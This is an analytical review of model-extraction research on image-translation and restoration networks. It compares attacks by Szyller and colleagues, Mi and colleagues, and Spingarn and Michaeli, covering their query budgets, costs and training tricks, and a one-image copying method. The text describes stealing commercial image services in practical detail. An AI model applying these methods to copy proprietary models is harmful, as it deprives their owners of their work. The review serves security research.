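Depending on the task, the target in the table below is a set of Monet paintings, a set of anime faces or the original high-resolution photograph. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for PSNR and SSIM. Each value is the mean of five runs.

| Test images | Measure | Victim against target | Surrogate against target | Surrogate against victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
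| Monet, victim's test set | FID | 58.05 | 61.62 | 42.86 |
| Monet, landscape benchmark | FID | 49.59 | 53.99 | 15.38 |
| Anime, victim's test set | FID | 69.02 | 108.68 | 106.63 |
| Anime, face benchmark | FID | 56.06 | 69.42 | 19.67 |
| Super-resolution, DIV2K | PSNR | 24.67 dB | 23.24 dB | 24.74 dB |
| Super-resolution, DIV2K | SSIM | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Super-resolution, benchmark | PSNR | 22.59 dB | 18.13 dB | 20.64 dB |
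| Super-resolution, benchmark | SSIM | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

The Monet surrogate did best, staying within 4.4 FID points of its victim on both test sets. It is hard to tell how much of the style it learned, because there is no score for the untouched photographs. Chen and colleagues included that kind of baseline, which shows how much of the measured similarity a surrogate would have without learning anything.

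The anime surrogate did reasonably well on the face benchmark but badly on the victim's own test set. That set has only 100 selfies, which inflates FID, but the victim's pictures of the same selfies scored 69.02 against real anime drawings, and the surrogate's pictures were further than that from the victim's. One possible reason is that the attacker trained on celebrity photographs, which are less like selfies than like the benchmark, itself largely made up of photographs of public figures.

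For super-resolution, Szyller and colleagues conclude that the surrogate "performs similarly" to the victim, but their measurements don't support this well. The fidelity scores of 24.74 and 20.64 dB correspond to RMSEs of 14.8 and 23.7 grey levels between the surrogate's outputs and the victim's, which is three to five times Spingarn and Michaeli's threshold. It is also doubtful that the surrogate could compete with the victim as a product. On the benchmark, its RMSE against the original photographs is about 32 grey levels (18.13 dB), compared with 19 for the victim. The surrogate may even be less accurate pixel by pixel than bicubic interpolation, which enlarges a picture with a fixed formula and usually scores in the low to mid 20s of decibels on collections like these.

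### What the raters could tell

For the user study of both style tasks, Szyller and colleagues recruited 125 participants through social media and institutional channels. For each task, participants saw 20 photographs in random order, each shown next to its styled version, with ten styled by the victim model and ten by the surrogate. On the five-point scale, the Monet victim averaged 3.20 and its surrogate 2.91. The anime models' averages were closer, at 3.11 and 3.08.

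The researchers first applied Welch's t-test, which starts from the assumption that the true averages are equal and gives the probability $p$ of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one by chance. It divides the gap by its standard error,

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}},$$

where $m$ is a model's mean rating, $s^2$ the variance of its ratings and $n$ their number. For anime, $p$ was 0.63, so the data gave no reason to think that the models differed. For Monet it was $1.8 \times 10^{-8}$, which all but rules out chance. People preferred the victim's paintings.

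A high $p$ does not prove that two models are equal, because a study too small to detect a difference would also produce one. Szyller and colleagues therefore added a pair of one-sided tests known as TOST, which start from the opposite assumption, that the true gap is larger than some margin. The models count as equivalent only if the data rule out such a gap in both directions. They set the margin at a Cohen's $d$ of 0.3, or three-tenths of the ratings' pooled standard deviation, and the models met this criterion on both tasks. This is compatible with the significant Monet result, since a study with 1,250 ratings per model can detect a gap smaller than the margin.

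However, the Monet result depends heavily on the choice of margin. The surrogate passes only if the margin is at least 0.38 rating points. The paper reports standard deviations of 1.59 and 1.76 for the Monet ratings, but its $p$-value fits only if these are variances. In that case, the margin of $d = 0.3$ equals 0.39 rating points, and the surrogate passed by 0.01 points. With a margin of $d = 0.2$, the conventional value for a small effect, it would have failed whether the figures are variances or standard deviations.

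The $p$-values also match a calculation that treats all 1,250 ratings as independent, although the ratings came from 125 people who each rated the same ten pictures. The study is therefore better evidence about those pictures than about the two models' output in general.

The human ratings also differed from FID on which attack worked better. On the benchmark images, the Monet surrogate was 4.4 FID points worse than its victim and the anime surrogate was 13.4 points worse, yet raters saw a clear difference only between the Monet surrogate and its victim. Szyller and colleagues take this as a sign that the field needs better automatic measures of perceived similarity.

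### Fewer queries and altered copies

The researchers repeated each attack with random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of the queries. The Monet surrogate stopped improving at 75%, or about 10,500 images, and the anime surrogate at 50%, or about 81,000. The researchers suggest that this is because Monet's style is consistent from one picture to the next and the large celebrity collection contains a lot of redundancy. The super-resolution surrogate kept improving up to the full 2,650 images. Only the super-resolution attack needed the entire training set for good results, although Spingarn and Michaeli later wrote that this was true of the attack in general.

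Below those levels, quality fell quickly. The Monet surrogate's FID on the victim's test set rose from 61.62 to 81.09 with half the queries. The anime surrogate's FID rose from 108.68 to 174.42 with a quarter of its queries, which was still more than 40,000 images. Removing a quarter of the super-resolution queries reduced SSIM on DIV2K from 0.80 to 0.61.

An attacker can stretch a limited set of queries through augmentation, which means altering the collected pairs on their own computer. The victim's owner sees no additional queries and no unusual pattern in them. The catch is that an altered pair is useful only if the victim would have given roughly that answer. For an alteration $T$ applied to both images, this means

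$$f(T(x)) \approx T(f(x)).$$

Mirroring should usually meet this condition, since a mirrored landscape is still a landscape and its Monet version should be mirrored too. Changing the contrast is less safe, because the victim model's output for a high-contrast photograph may not be a high-contrast version of its output for the original.

The results broadly follow this reasoning. The table shows scores on the victims' own test sets for surrogates trained on reduced data.

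| Training set | No augmentation | Mirroring | Rotation by 5° | Random crop | 20% more contrast | All queries, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 50% (FID) | 81.09 | 76.22 | 77.84 | 81.09 | 80.97 | 61.62 |
| Anime, 25% (FID) | 174.42 | 165.69 | 170.93 | 207.04 | 174.42 | 108.68 |
| Super-resolution, 75% (SSIM) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 | not tested | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Mirroring helped in all three tasks, but it recovered only 13% to 25% of the performance lost to the missing queries. Cropping made the anime surrogate much worse, perhaps because it removed parts of the face that give the model context. Extra contrast left the averages almost unchanged but made the style-transfer results less consistent between runs. None of the alterations improved the Monet or anime surrogates once their performance had plateaued.

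Szyller and colleagues priced the attacks at \$0.016 per query, OpenAI's charge for a 256 × 256 image in January 2023. That comes to about \$160 for Monet, \$1,250 for anime and \$50 for super-resolution, counting only the queries needed to reach a plateau. They call these figures an upper bound because the price was for a much larger text-to-image model. But actual translation services can charge more. At the \$0.09 per image that Mi and colleagues found at Imglarger, the 80,000 anime queries would cost \$7,200.

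### A working imitation

Szyller and colleagues state that their attacker wants a comparable service, not an exact replica. By that standard, the Monet and anime attacks largely succeeded, at least on photographs like those the attacker had collected. But in super-resolution, the only task in which the researchers compared outputs pixel by pixel, the victim's and surrogate's outputs differed widely. Adversarial examples that fooled a CycleGAN victim also didn't fool its Pix2Pix surrogate, which suggests that a surrogate may be a poor place to test attacks meant for the victim.

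Mi and colleagues later reran the attack under the name "Artist-Copy" and found that a surrogate copying a horse-to-zebra model was poor at adding stripes to horses. They attributed much of the problem to differences between the attacker's images and the victim's training data, and improved the results by changing how they trained the surrogate.

Spingarn and Michaeli made a much closer copy with far less data. From a single 512 × 512 example, they copied an SRGAN model with a fidelity of 38.10 dB on DIV2K, an RMSE of 3.2 grey levels. Szyller and colleagues' surrogate had an RMSE of 14.8 on photographs from the same collection after 2,650 queries. Sharing the victim's architecture helped, but Spingarn and Michaeli's copy of SRGAN with a different architecture, made from a 320 × 480 example and tested on another set of photographs, still reached 32.86 dB, an RMSE of 5.8.

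A shortage of queries therefore probably doesn't explain the large gap between the 2021 super-resolution surrogate and its victim. Architecture probably doesn't either, since SRResNet is closely related to SRGAN's generator. That leaves differences in training, which neither study isolates. For example, if Szyller and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger query set would also have meant more updates to the surrogate's weights, and some of the apparent benefit of extra queries would have come from longer training.

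## When the attacker's images differ from the victim's training data

Mi and colleagues attribute the weakness of the copied horse-to-zebra model to domain shift, a difference in distribution between the attacker's query images and the victim model's training images. Owners keep their training images secret, so an attacker can rarely avoid some mismatch. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attacks by how the query data relate to the victim's training domain, and calls similar data the most straightforward case. It adds that the Copycat CNN attack succeeded even with random data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes between attacks that start from an existing dataset and data-free ones.

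### What a surrogate learns from a failed translation

The horse-to-zebra victim was trained mainly on pictures of horses in the wild. The attacker's 2,623 horse pictures, from a public collection of animal images, also include sculptures and paintings. The victim model fails to turn some of these into zebras, and each failure gives the attacker an input-output pair whose output is not a zebra. Mi and colleagues show similar failures by a commercial service that turns faces into cartoons.

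They call such pairs noise, although a deterministic victim treats the same statue in the same way every time. With unlimited queries and enough capacity, the surrogate $g$ would match the victim $f$ on both statues and living horses, whatever the proportion of each. The harm comes from having too few examples. After a couple of thousand pictures, the surrogate may not have learned where the victim's behaviour changes, so it may put faint or patchy stripes on a living horse. An adversarial loss can make this worse, because the surrogate's discriminator learns what a good result looks like from the victim's outputs, and failed translations teach it to accept some horses without stripes.

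These pairs are errors only if the attacker wants task performance. For fidelity, the surrogate should also return an unstriped statue, since the victim would return it again. An attacker who only wanted a working zebra filter could discard the failures, though it would already have paid for those queries. Mi and colleagues don't test this. They keep all the pairs and change the surrogate's training by adding a loss term for fine detail and using an optimizer that favours flat minima.

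### Matching fine detail with wavelets

A discrete wavelet transform splits an image into four bands, each half as wide and half as high as the original. The low-frequency band, LL, is a small version of the picture. The other three, LH, HL and HH, hold the detail that the small version lacks. Mi and colleagues don't name the wavelet they used, but the simplest one, the Haar wavelet, shows the principle. For a 2 × 2 block with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, it computes

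$$\text{LL} = \frac{a+b+c+d}{2}, \qquad \text{left–right} = \frac{a-b+c-d}{2},$$

$$\text{top–bottom} = \frac{a+b-c-d}{2}, \qquad \text{diagonal} = \frac{a-b-c+d}{2}.$$

The three differences are the detail bands. Earlier research had found that GANs get the low frequencies roughly right but often do badly on the high ones, so Mi and colleagues penalize the surrogate for differences in the detail bands alone:

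$$L_w^p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_A} \big\| \Psi_p^H(g(x)) - \Psi_p^H(f(x)) \big\|_1.$$

Here $p_A$ is the distribution of the attacker's images, and $\Psi_p^H$ extracts the detail bands after $p$ rounds of the transform. The total loss is

$$L = L_o + \alpha L_w^p,$$

where $L_o$ is the ordinary loss of the surrogate's training method, such as Pix2Pix, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term.

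Suppose the victim generates the edge of a vertical zebra stripe, with a light pixel (200) next to a dark one (40) in both rows. The table compares three possible surrogate outputs. The top–bottom and diagonal differences are zero in every case.

| Block | Top row | Bottom row | LL | Left–right detail | Summed pixel error | Wavelet penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's stripe | 200, 40 | 200, 40 | 240 | 160 | – | – |
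| Surrogate: plain grey | 120, 120 | 120, 120 | 240 | 0 | 320 | 160 |
| Surrogate: stripe, 20 levels too bright | 220, 60 | 220, 60 | 280 | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Surrogate: light and dark swapped | 40, 200 | 40, 200 | 240 | −160 | 640 | 320 |

The wavelet term ignores the error in brightness and penalizes the missing stripe. But it penalizes a misplaced stripe twice as heavily as a missing one, just as the pixel error does. The adversarial loss is therefore still needed to push the surrogate towards stripes when the surrogate can't predict their position.

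Mi and colleagues set $p = 2$. In the standard form of the transform, the second round splits the LL band again, capturing detail at twice the scale. They raised $\alpha$ gradually, up to 0.15 for style transfer and 0.25 for super-resolution, to keep the term from interfering too much with the rest of the loss.

According to the paper's overview of the method, the transform decomposes the attacker's input images and the victim's outputs, but the formula compares the outputs of the two models. The formula makes more sense, because penalizing differences between a horse and its zebra version would discourage the attacker's model from adding stripes.

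They also describe the term as penalizing high-frequency noise and reducing the surrogate's complexity, but the formula doesn't separate noise from useful detail. It pulls the surrogate towards whatever fine detail the victim produced, including the lack of stripes on a statue. That should make the copy closer in general, and the term would be a reasonable addition even if the attacker had the victim's training photographs.

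### Training towards flat minima

The second change is sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, a training method that Foret and others proposed in 2020. It looks for weights $w$ at which the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. The sharpness of the loss at $w$ is the largest increase within a distance $\rho$:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w).$$

Two valleys can have the same lowest loss but different widths, such as $\tfrac12 w^2$ and $\tfrac12 \cdot 100\,w^2$. With $\rho = 0.05$, the value Mi and colleagues used for style transfer, the sharpness at the bottom is 0.00125 in the first valley and 0.125 in the second. Ordinary training minimizes only the loss, which is equal at both minima. SAM minimizes the loss plus the sharpness, which equals the highest loss within distance $\rho$ of the weights, so it favours the wide valley.

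Finding the exact worst point would be expensive, so SAM approximates it with the gradient. Each update has two steps. The first computes the gradient at the current weights and makes a trial move of length $\rho$ in the direction that increases the loss fastest:

$$\epsilon(w) = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_w L(w)}{\|\nabla_w L(w)\|_2}.$$

The second computes the gradient again at the trial point and applies it to the original weights, with learning rate $\eta$:

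$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w L(w)\big|_{w+\epsilon(w)}.$$

Mi and colleagues knew of no earlier report of GAN training with SAM. Their version makes the two-step update for each generator and then for each discriminator. The discriminator's final step has a plus sign, because it tries to increase the loss that the generator tries to reduce:

$$w^D_{t+1} = w^D_t + \eta\, \nabla_{w^D} L\big|_{w^D+\epsilon(w^D)}.$$

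The printed formulas leave the sign of the discriminator's trial move unchanged, which looks like a mistake. The discriminator is trained to raise $L$, so its worst nearby point lies in the direction that lowers $L$. As printed, the trial move goes to a better point for the discriminator instead of a worse one. The code may differ from the formulas.

The argument that flat minima help under domain shift is informal. If the loss on the images that matter has much the same shape as the loss on the attacker's images, but a slightly shifted minimum, a solution in a wide valley will still be good, while one in a narrow valley may not be. Mi and colleagues plotted the loss around their horse-to-zebra surrogate and found it visibly flatter with SAM. The plot confirms that SAM flattened the loss, but not that flatness caused the improvement in the images.

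### Laboratory results

For both style-transfer tasks, the victim was a CycleGAN model and the surrogate used Pix2Pix. The baseline was the attack by Szyller and colleagues. The table gives FIDs on the victim's test set. Those for task performance use real zebra pictures or Van Gogh paintings as the target.

| Task | Queries | Surrogate training | Task performance | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
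| Horse to zebra | – | Victim model itself | 63.08 | – |
| Horse to zebra | 2,623 | Baseline | 115.09 | 75.65 |
| Horse to zebra | 2,623 | Wavelet term only | 100.69 | 68.01 |
| Horse to zebra | 2,623 | SAM only | 104.04 | 70.72 |
| Horse to zebra | 2,623 | Both | 82.63 | 57.87 |
| Horse to zebra | 5,372 | Baseline | 86.88 | 59.96 |
| Photo to Van Gogh | – | Victim model itself | 109.78 | – |
| Photo to Van Gogh | 2,000 | Baseline | 112.31 | 59.83 |
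| Photo to Van Gogh | 2,000 | Both | 110.00 | 59.09 |
| Photo to Van Gogh | 4,000 | Baseline | 120.55 | 64.27 |

On the zebra task, the wavelet term and SAM together closed 62% of the gap between the baseline surrogate and the victim. The wavelet term alone improved task performance by 14.40 points and SAM alone by 11.05, but using both improved it by 32.46, more than the sum of the separate gains. The improved surrogate also drew the stripes properly in the sample pictures.

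This is good evidence that the combination works on that task, but weaker evidence about why. The wavelet term gives extra weight to matching the victim's output, and increasing the weight on Pix2Pix's existing L1 term might have produced some of the same improvement. SAM computes two gradients per update, so a fair comparison would give the baseline roughly twice as many updates. Mi and colleagues report neither comparison, and they tested the two parts separately only on horses.

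The Van Gogh result shows little either way. The baseline was already within 2.53 points of the victim, so task performance had almost no room to improve. With twice as many queries, the baseline became 8.24 points worse. This is consistent with Mi and colleagues' argument that domain shift limits attacks that rely on sending more queries, but it could also be chance variation between training runs. If it is, gains of 2.31 points in task performance and 0.74 in fidelity mean very little. Mi and colleagues give one FID per setting, but across the five runs by Szyller and colleagues, the task-performance FIDs of surrogates trained on all the queries had standard deviations of about 1 to 3 points. The zebra improvement is far larger than that.

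The new method does beat the baseline with half the queries on both style-transfer tasks. But doubling the queries on the zebra task improved the baseline by 28.21 points, compared with the new method's gain of 32.46, so a shortage of pictures seems to explain much of the baseline's poor result. Mi and colleagues don't say where the extra 2,749 horse pictures came from. If those pictures were closer to the victim's training images than the first set, they would also have reduced the domain shift.

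### Super-resolution of anime frames

The super-resolution victim was Real-ESRGAN, a public model trained on photographs. The attacker queried it with 2,000 frames from anime films, including some by Hayao Miyazaki and Makoto Shinkai. Mi and colleagues tested the surrogate on 200 other frames. The main paper and its supplement give different figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

| Surrogate training | Queries | PSNR against correct image | PSNR against victim | LPIPS against victim |
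|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,000 | 27.67 dB | 27.89 dB | 0.156 |
| Baseline | 4,000 | 28.44 dB | 28.56 dB | 0.080 |
| Both changes, main paper | 2,000 | 29.73 dB | 29.73 dB | 0.141 |
| Both changes, supplement | 2,000 | 29.56 dB | 29.88 dB | 0.077 |

The paper's text reports a fidelity gain of 2.16 dB, but the main table implies 1.84 dB and the supplement 1.99 dB. These differences are small, but the two tables also disagree on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, and this affects the claim about queries. In the supplement, the new method with 2,000 queries is slightly closer to the victim than the baseline with 4,000 (0.077 against 0.080), while in the main table it is much further away (0.141). Its PSNR is higher than the baseline's in both tables.

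This experiment also probably doesn't test the kind of domain shift seen with the horse statues. Anime frames differ from the photographs that Real-ESRGAN was trained on, but the victim scored 34.56 dB against the correct frames, so it doesn't seem to have returned many poor pictures for the surrogate to learn from. The surrogate's training and test images also came from the same collection. An improvement under these conditions looks like the result of better training in general.

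Part of the improvement may come from the choice of surrogate. For super-resolution, Mi and colleagues used CycleGAN, whose standard loss never compares the surrogate's output with the victim's output for the same input. The wavelet term adds that comparison. In the zebra ablation, the baseline is the surrogate without the two changes. If the same is true for super-resolution, the baseline had the matched pairs but its loss did not use the matching, and almost any term that did might have helped.

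Even the improved copy isn't very close. Its fidelity of 29.73 dB is an RMSE of 8.3 grey levels, compared with 10.3 for the baseline. Spingarn and Michaeli use a threshold of 5. They reached between 35.68 and 40.97 dB on BSRGAN, another super-resolution model trained with an adversarial loss, using a single 320 × 480 pair and plain L2 training. Their task was easier in some ways, because the surrogate had the victim's architecture and every image had the same degradation. Spingarn and Michaeli don't compare their method with Mi and colleagues' method, so these two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from the training loss.

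A stronger test would vary the domain shift itself. Researchers could train the same surrogate once on queries that resemble the victim's training images and once on an equal number that don't. If the wavelet term and SAM counteract domain shift, they should help much more in the second case. Mi and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Their laboratory victims were also all GANs, so the results may not carry over to restorers trained with a distortion loss or to diffusion models.

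### Tests on two commercial services

Mi and colleagues also copied three functions of two commercial services. Imglarger offers two face filters, one for flat cartoons and one for a three-dimensional look, and Baidu AI Cloud turns pictures such as landscapes into cartoons. The researchers sent each function 2,000 randomly selected photographs. They compared the surrogate's outputs with the service's on another 200 faces or 150 landscapes. The table gives the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) multiplied by 100.

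| Function | Baseline FID | New method FID | Baseline KID | New method KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imglarger, flat face cartoon | 63.20 | 59.61 | 1.79 ± 0.27 | 1.36 ± 0.20 |
| Imglarger, 3D face cartoon | 60.89 | 51.67 | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 0.61 ± 0.13 |
| Baidu, landscape cartoon | 68.55 | 64.65 | 1.47 ± 0.21 | 1.21 ± 0.20 |

The new method did better on all three, most clearly on the 3D cartoons. For landscapes, the KID ranges overlap.

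Mi and colleagues did not have the services' training data, so they could measure only fidelity, and FID and KID measure it only for the cartoons as a group. They had both models' versions of every test photograph and could have compared matching outputs pixel by pixel or with a perceptual metric, but they report no such comparison for these services. They also give no score for the untouched photographs.

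The sample pictures make it plausible that the surrogates learned the general look of each filter. Mi and colleagues call the services "extremely vulnerable", which seems too strong for a test of three functions with scores calculated over whole sets of images, especially as the test photographs came from the same collections as the queries. A customer's badly lit or sideways selfie would be a harder test than another aligned and cropped portrait. Other researchers can't easily check the results, because Mi and colleagues offered the code for the commercial tests only to legitimate researchers on request.

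Cost would hardly have been an obstacle. At the listed prices, 2,000 queries cost \$180 for each of the two face filters (\$0.09 per image) and between about \$13 and \$123 for the landscape filter, for a total of about \$373 to \$483. The test images would add another \$37 to \$45. If the baseline needed twice as many queries to perform as well, an attacker would pay at most another \$180 per function. Halving the number of queries therefore saves little money, but would matter more against a service that limits or monitors how many images a customer sends.

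## Copying a model from a single input-output pair

Szyller and colleagues sent thousands of images to each victim model, and Mi and colleagues tried to halve that number. Spingarn and Michaeli used only one image and its output, and their training method was simpler than either group's. They posted the work in June 2024 and published it in 2026 at WACV, a computer vision conference.

### The training method

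The attacker has one input image $x$ and the victim model's output $f(x)$. They give a surrogate $g_\theta$ random starting weights $\theta$ and adjust the weights until its output matches:

$$\min_\theta \|f(x) - g_\theta(x)\|^2.$$

This is the plain L2 loss, with no discriminator, perceptual term or wavelets. Spingarn and Michaeli tried other losses and found this one worked best. The attacker doesn't need to know which loss the owner used to train the victim.

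The attacker needs a suitable image. In the first version of the work, Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli assume that the attacker knows what kind of pictures the surrogate will handle and chooses the example accordingly. To copy a denoiser for use on noisy street scenes, the attacker would ideally query it with a street scene that has the same amount of noise. They also assume that the attacker receives the output as an 8-bit file without lossy compression.

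Training makes 2,000 passes over the pair with the Adam optimizer. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and drops by a factor of ten after 1,200 passes and again after 1,800. On a single workstation graphics card, training took Spingarn and Michaeli between 3.55 minutes for SRCNN, a small super-resolution network, with a 128 × 128 example and 22.48 minutes for a SwinIR denoiser with a 512 × 512 example. Memory is a tighter limit than time. SRCNN took as little as 85 MiB, but Restormer, a large transformer, took about 36 GiB with a 512 × 512 example, more than consumer graphics cards usually have.

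### One image as many training examples

A convolutional network is roughly shift-equivariant, which means that moving the input a few pixels to the left moves the output by the same amount and changes nothing else. Suppose that each output pixel also depends only on a $k \times k$ window of the input, the receptive field. The whole network then amounts to one small function $\varphi_f$, applied at every pixel $p$:

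$$f(x)_p = \varphi_f(P_p x),$$

where $P_p x$ is the window of $x$ centred on $p$. If the surrogate has the same structure, its loss on one image splits into a sum over pixels:

$$\|f(x)-g_\theta(x)\|^2 = \sum_p \big(\varphi_f(P_p x) - \varphi_{g}(P_p x)\big)^2.$$

That is the loss for learning $\varphi_f$ from an ordinary training set with one example per pixel. A 31 × 31 window fits into a 320 × 480 image in $(320-30)(480-30) = 290 \times 450 = 130{,}500$ positions, so a single image supplies that many windows, each with its correct output.

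Most of these windows overlap, however. Two neighbouring ones share 30 of their 31 columns, or about 97% of their pixels. Counting only windows placed side by side gives a far smaller number:

| Example size | 31 × 31 windows, all positions | 31 × 31 windows, side by side | 50 × 50 windows, all positions | 50 × 50 windows, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 9,604 | 16 | 6,241 | 4 |
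| 320 × 480 | 130,500 | 150 | 116,801 | 54 |
| 512 × 512 | 232,324 | 256 | 214,369 | 100 |

The useful number lies between the two counts. For example, sliding a window across the edge of a roof gives the network the same edge at 31 different positions, and the victim model may process each one slightly differently.

Other researchers had already used single images as collections of patches. *SinGAN* (Rott Shaham, Dekel and Michaeli, 2019) trained a pyramid of small convolutional GANs on one photograph, each learning what patches look like at a different scale, and used it to generate new pictures with the same textures. *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell, 2026) has the same goal but avoids training by working directly with a dataset of the image's patches. Both methods model the distribution of patches in one picture, so their results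 are variations on that picture. A surrogate instead learns what the victim does to a patch, and this can carry over to a different scene.

Practical restoration models don't process every patch identically and independently of the rest of the image. In 4x super-resolution, shifting the input by one pixel shifts the output by four, so the network computes sixteen slightly different functions, one for each position in a 4 × 4 block of output pixels. SwinIR divides the image into small squares and computes attention (learned weights for combining information from different places) within each, so its treatment of a patch depends partly on where the squares fall. Restormer computes attention across feature channels using the whole image, so in principle every input pixel can affect every output pixel. Under a strict reading of the argument that each patch is a separate training example, a single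 input-output pair would then give the attacker only one example.

### Measuring the effective receptive field

What matters for copying is how much distant pixels actually change the output. Spingarn and Michaeli tested this by feeding each denoiser two copies of a noisy photograph that differed only by a small change $\delta$ to the centre pixel $c$. They then averaged the absolute difference between the two outputs over the DIV2K test photographs:

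$$D(p) = \mathbb{E}_x \big| f(x + \delta e_c)_p - f(x)_p \big|,$$

where $e_c$ is an image that is 1 at the centre pixel and 0 elsewhere. The region where $D(p)$ is noticeably above zero is the effective receptive field. Strictly, the test finds which output pixels respond to one input pixel, not which input pixels affect one output pixel. For a shift-equivariant network the two regions are mirror images of each other, so they have the same size.

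Spingarn and Michaeli conclude that the effective receptive field of every denoiser they tested, including those with attention, "can be considered no larger than" 50 × 50 pixels. They found the same for models trained on other restoration tasks. A transformer that could use the whole image had apparently learned to denoise each pixel mostly from its surroundings. This makes sense when noise is independent from pixel to pixel, because distant parts of the image provide little information about the noise at a given pixel.

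The researchers judged the 50 × 50 limit from plots with a logarithmic colour scale and give no cut-off for a noticeable influence. The test could also miss many small influences that add up. Suppose brightening any one pixel outside the window by one grey level changed an output pixel by 0.00001 levels. That would look negligible, but a 512 × 512 image has 259,644 pixels outside a 50 × 50 window, so brightening them all could change that output pixel by about 2.6 levels. A model that estimates the overall noise level before removing the noise might behave like this.

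Spingarn and Michaeli found that a surrogate sometimes had a smaller effective receptive field than its victim, probably because one image contains too little information about long-range relationships. They report that this did not harm the copying, so the victim's weak response to distant pixels seems to have made little difference on the test images, at least when every image had the same degradation.

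### A proof for linear filters

Spingarn and Michaeli support the patch argument with a theorem adapted from Phuong and Lampert's 2019 work on distillation, the training of one network to imitate another. It covers a victim model that is a single linear filter with $w \times h$ weights. The filter slides over a one-channel image of $n \times m$ pixels, with zeros beyond the edges, and returns an image of the same size. The attacker trains a filter of the same form on one image by gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem states that if

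$$wh \le nm,$$

the surrogate almost surely becomes identical to the victim.

As with the 5 × 5 filter described earlier, each output pixel gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. The smallest two-dimensional case has four weights and four output pixels. Let the filter multiply a pixel by $a$, its right neighbour by $b$, the pixel below by $c$ and the one diagonally below to the right by $d$, and add the results. Suppose the attacker has this pair:

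$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 30 & 14 \\ 9 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom-right pixel has only zeros around it, so its equation contains one unknown. The others follow in turn:

$$\begin{aligned} a &= 4,\\ 2a + b &= 9 \;\Rightarrow\; b = 1,\\ 3a + c &= 14 \;\Rightarrow\; c = 2,\\ 5a + 3b + 2c + d &= 30 \;\Rightarrow\; d = 3. \end{aligned}$$

Four overlapping windows were enough to determine all four weights, so overlap does no harm here as long as the equations are independent. "Almost surely" excludes unlucky images, such as one where the bottom-right pixel of $x$ is 0. The first equation would then be $0 = 0$, and the attacker couldn't find all the weights. With an ordinary-sized photograph, the extra equations also help average out rounding errors.

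The printed condition compares only areas, which can't be quite enough. A strip one pixel high and 100 pixels wide has as many pixels as a 10 × 10 filter has weights, but nine of the filter's ten rows would multiply only the zeros of the padding. The image has to be reasonably large in both directions, as any normal photograph is.

A more serious limit is that restorers are neither linear nor single-layered. Restormer has about 26 million weights, or about 33 for every value in a 512 × 512 colour output, so many different settings of the weights could fit the pair perfectly. Some of these would compute the same function as the original, but others would fail on every other picture. The theorem doesn't explain why training should find a good one. Spingarn and Michaeli call their theoretical discussion preliminary, and the evidence that copying works on deep networks comes from experiments.

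### Copying networks with random weights

To see which properties of a victim matter, Spingarn and Michaeli built artificial victims by giving random weights to convolutional networks modelled on DnCNN. The surrogate was a U-Net, a common image-to-image architecture, with a receptive field of 54 × 54. They varied one property at a time:

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on the surrogate's fidelity |
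|---|---|---|
| Victim's receptive field, from 7 × 7 to 61 × 61, by adding layers | One 320 × 320 example | Much lower with a larger receptive field |
| Victim's number of weights, by adding channels to each layer | 31 × 31 receptive field | Slightly lower with more weights |
| Size of the example image | 31 × 31 receptive field | Higher with a larger image |

The results go in the direction the patch argument predicts. With a larger window, each image contains fewer separate windows, and the surrogate has to take more pixels into account in each one. The number of weights matters much less, which fits the fact that Restormer's 26 million weights did not prevent copying.

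Using random networks as victims also rules out the possibility that the surrogate matches the victim without copying it. A random network performs no useful task, so a surrogate can match it on new images only by learning from its outputs.

The experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the receptive field. Adding layers makes a network deeper as well as widening its window, and a deeper random network may compute a more complicated function. The test with extra channels controls for the number of weights but not for depth. Dilated convolutions, which spread the same few weights over a wider area, would have widened the window without adding layers. At the upper end of the range, the victim's 61 × 61 window was also larger than the surrogate's 54 × 54, so some pixels that affected the victim's output could not affect the surrogate's.

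### Results on restoration models

The main experiments used trained restorers as victims. For each victim and test collection, Spingarn and Michaeli cropped a randomly chosen image, trained a surrogate with the victim's architecture on the crop, and measured fidelity on the rest of the collection. They repeated this ten times and averaged the PSNRs. All these tests were non-blind. For deblurring, every image had a Gaussian blur of width 5 and very slight noise. The super-resolution and denoising victims were existing models, but they retrained the two deblurring networks for this blur.

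The table gives the surrogate's PSNR against the victim for one collection per model, plus the three combinations that scored below the 34.15 dB threshold with a 320 × 480 example. Dashes mark collections whose photographs are too small for the largest crop.

| Task | Victim model | Test images | 128 × 128 example | 320 × 480 example | 512 × 512 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution | SRCNN | DIV2K | 34.98 | 37.85 | 41.58 |
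| Super-resolution | EDSR | DIV2K | 36.50 | 38.87 | 48.47 |
| Super-resolution | SwinIR | DIV2K | 35.16 | 38.47 | 48.15 |
| Super-resolution | SwinIR | Urban100 | 24.44 | 31.17 | 34.55 |
| Super-resolution | SRGAN | DIV2K | 33.56 | 35.85 | 38.10 |
| Super-resolution | BSRGAN | DIV2K | 34.26 | 37.16 | 41.05 |
| Denoising | DnCNN | Kodak24 | 33.11 | 36.54 | 42.80 |
| Denoising | SwinIR | Kodak24 | 34.36 | 36.24 | 43.11 |
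| Denoising | Restormer | Kodak24 | 35.55 | 37.01 | 46.42 |
| Denoising | SCUNet | Kodak24 | 34.19 | 36.87 | 38.51 |
| Denoising | SCUNet | CBSD68 | 32.32 | 34.13 | – |
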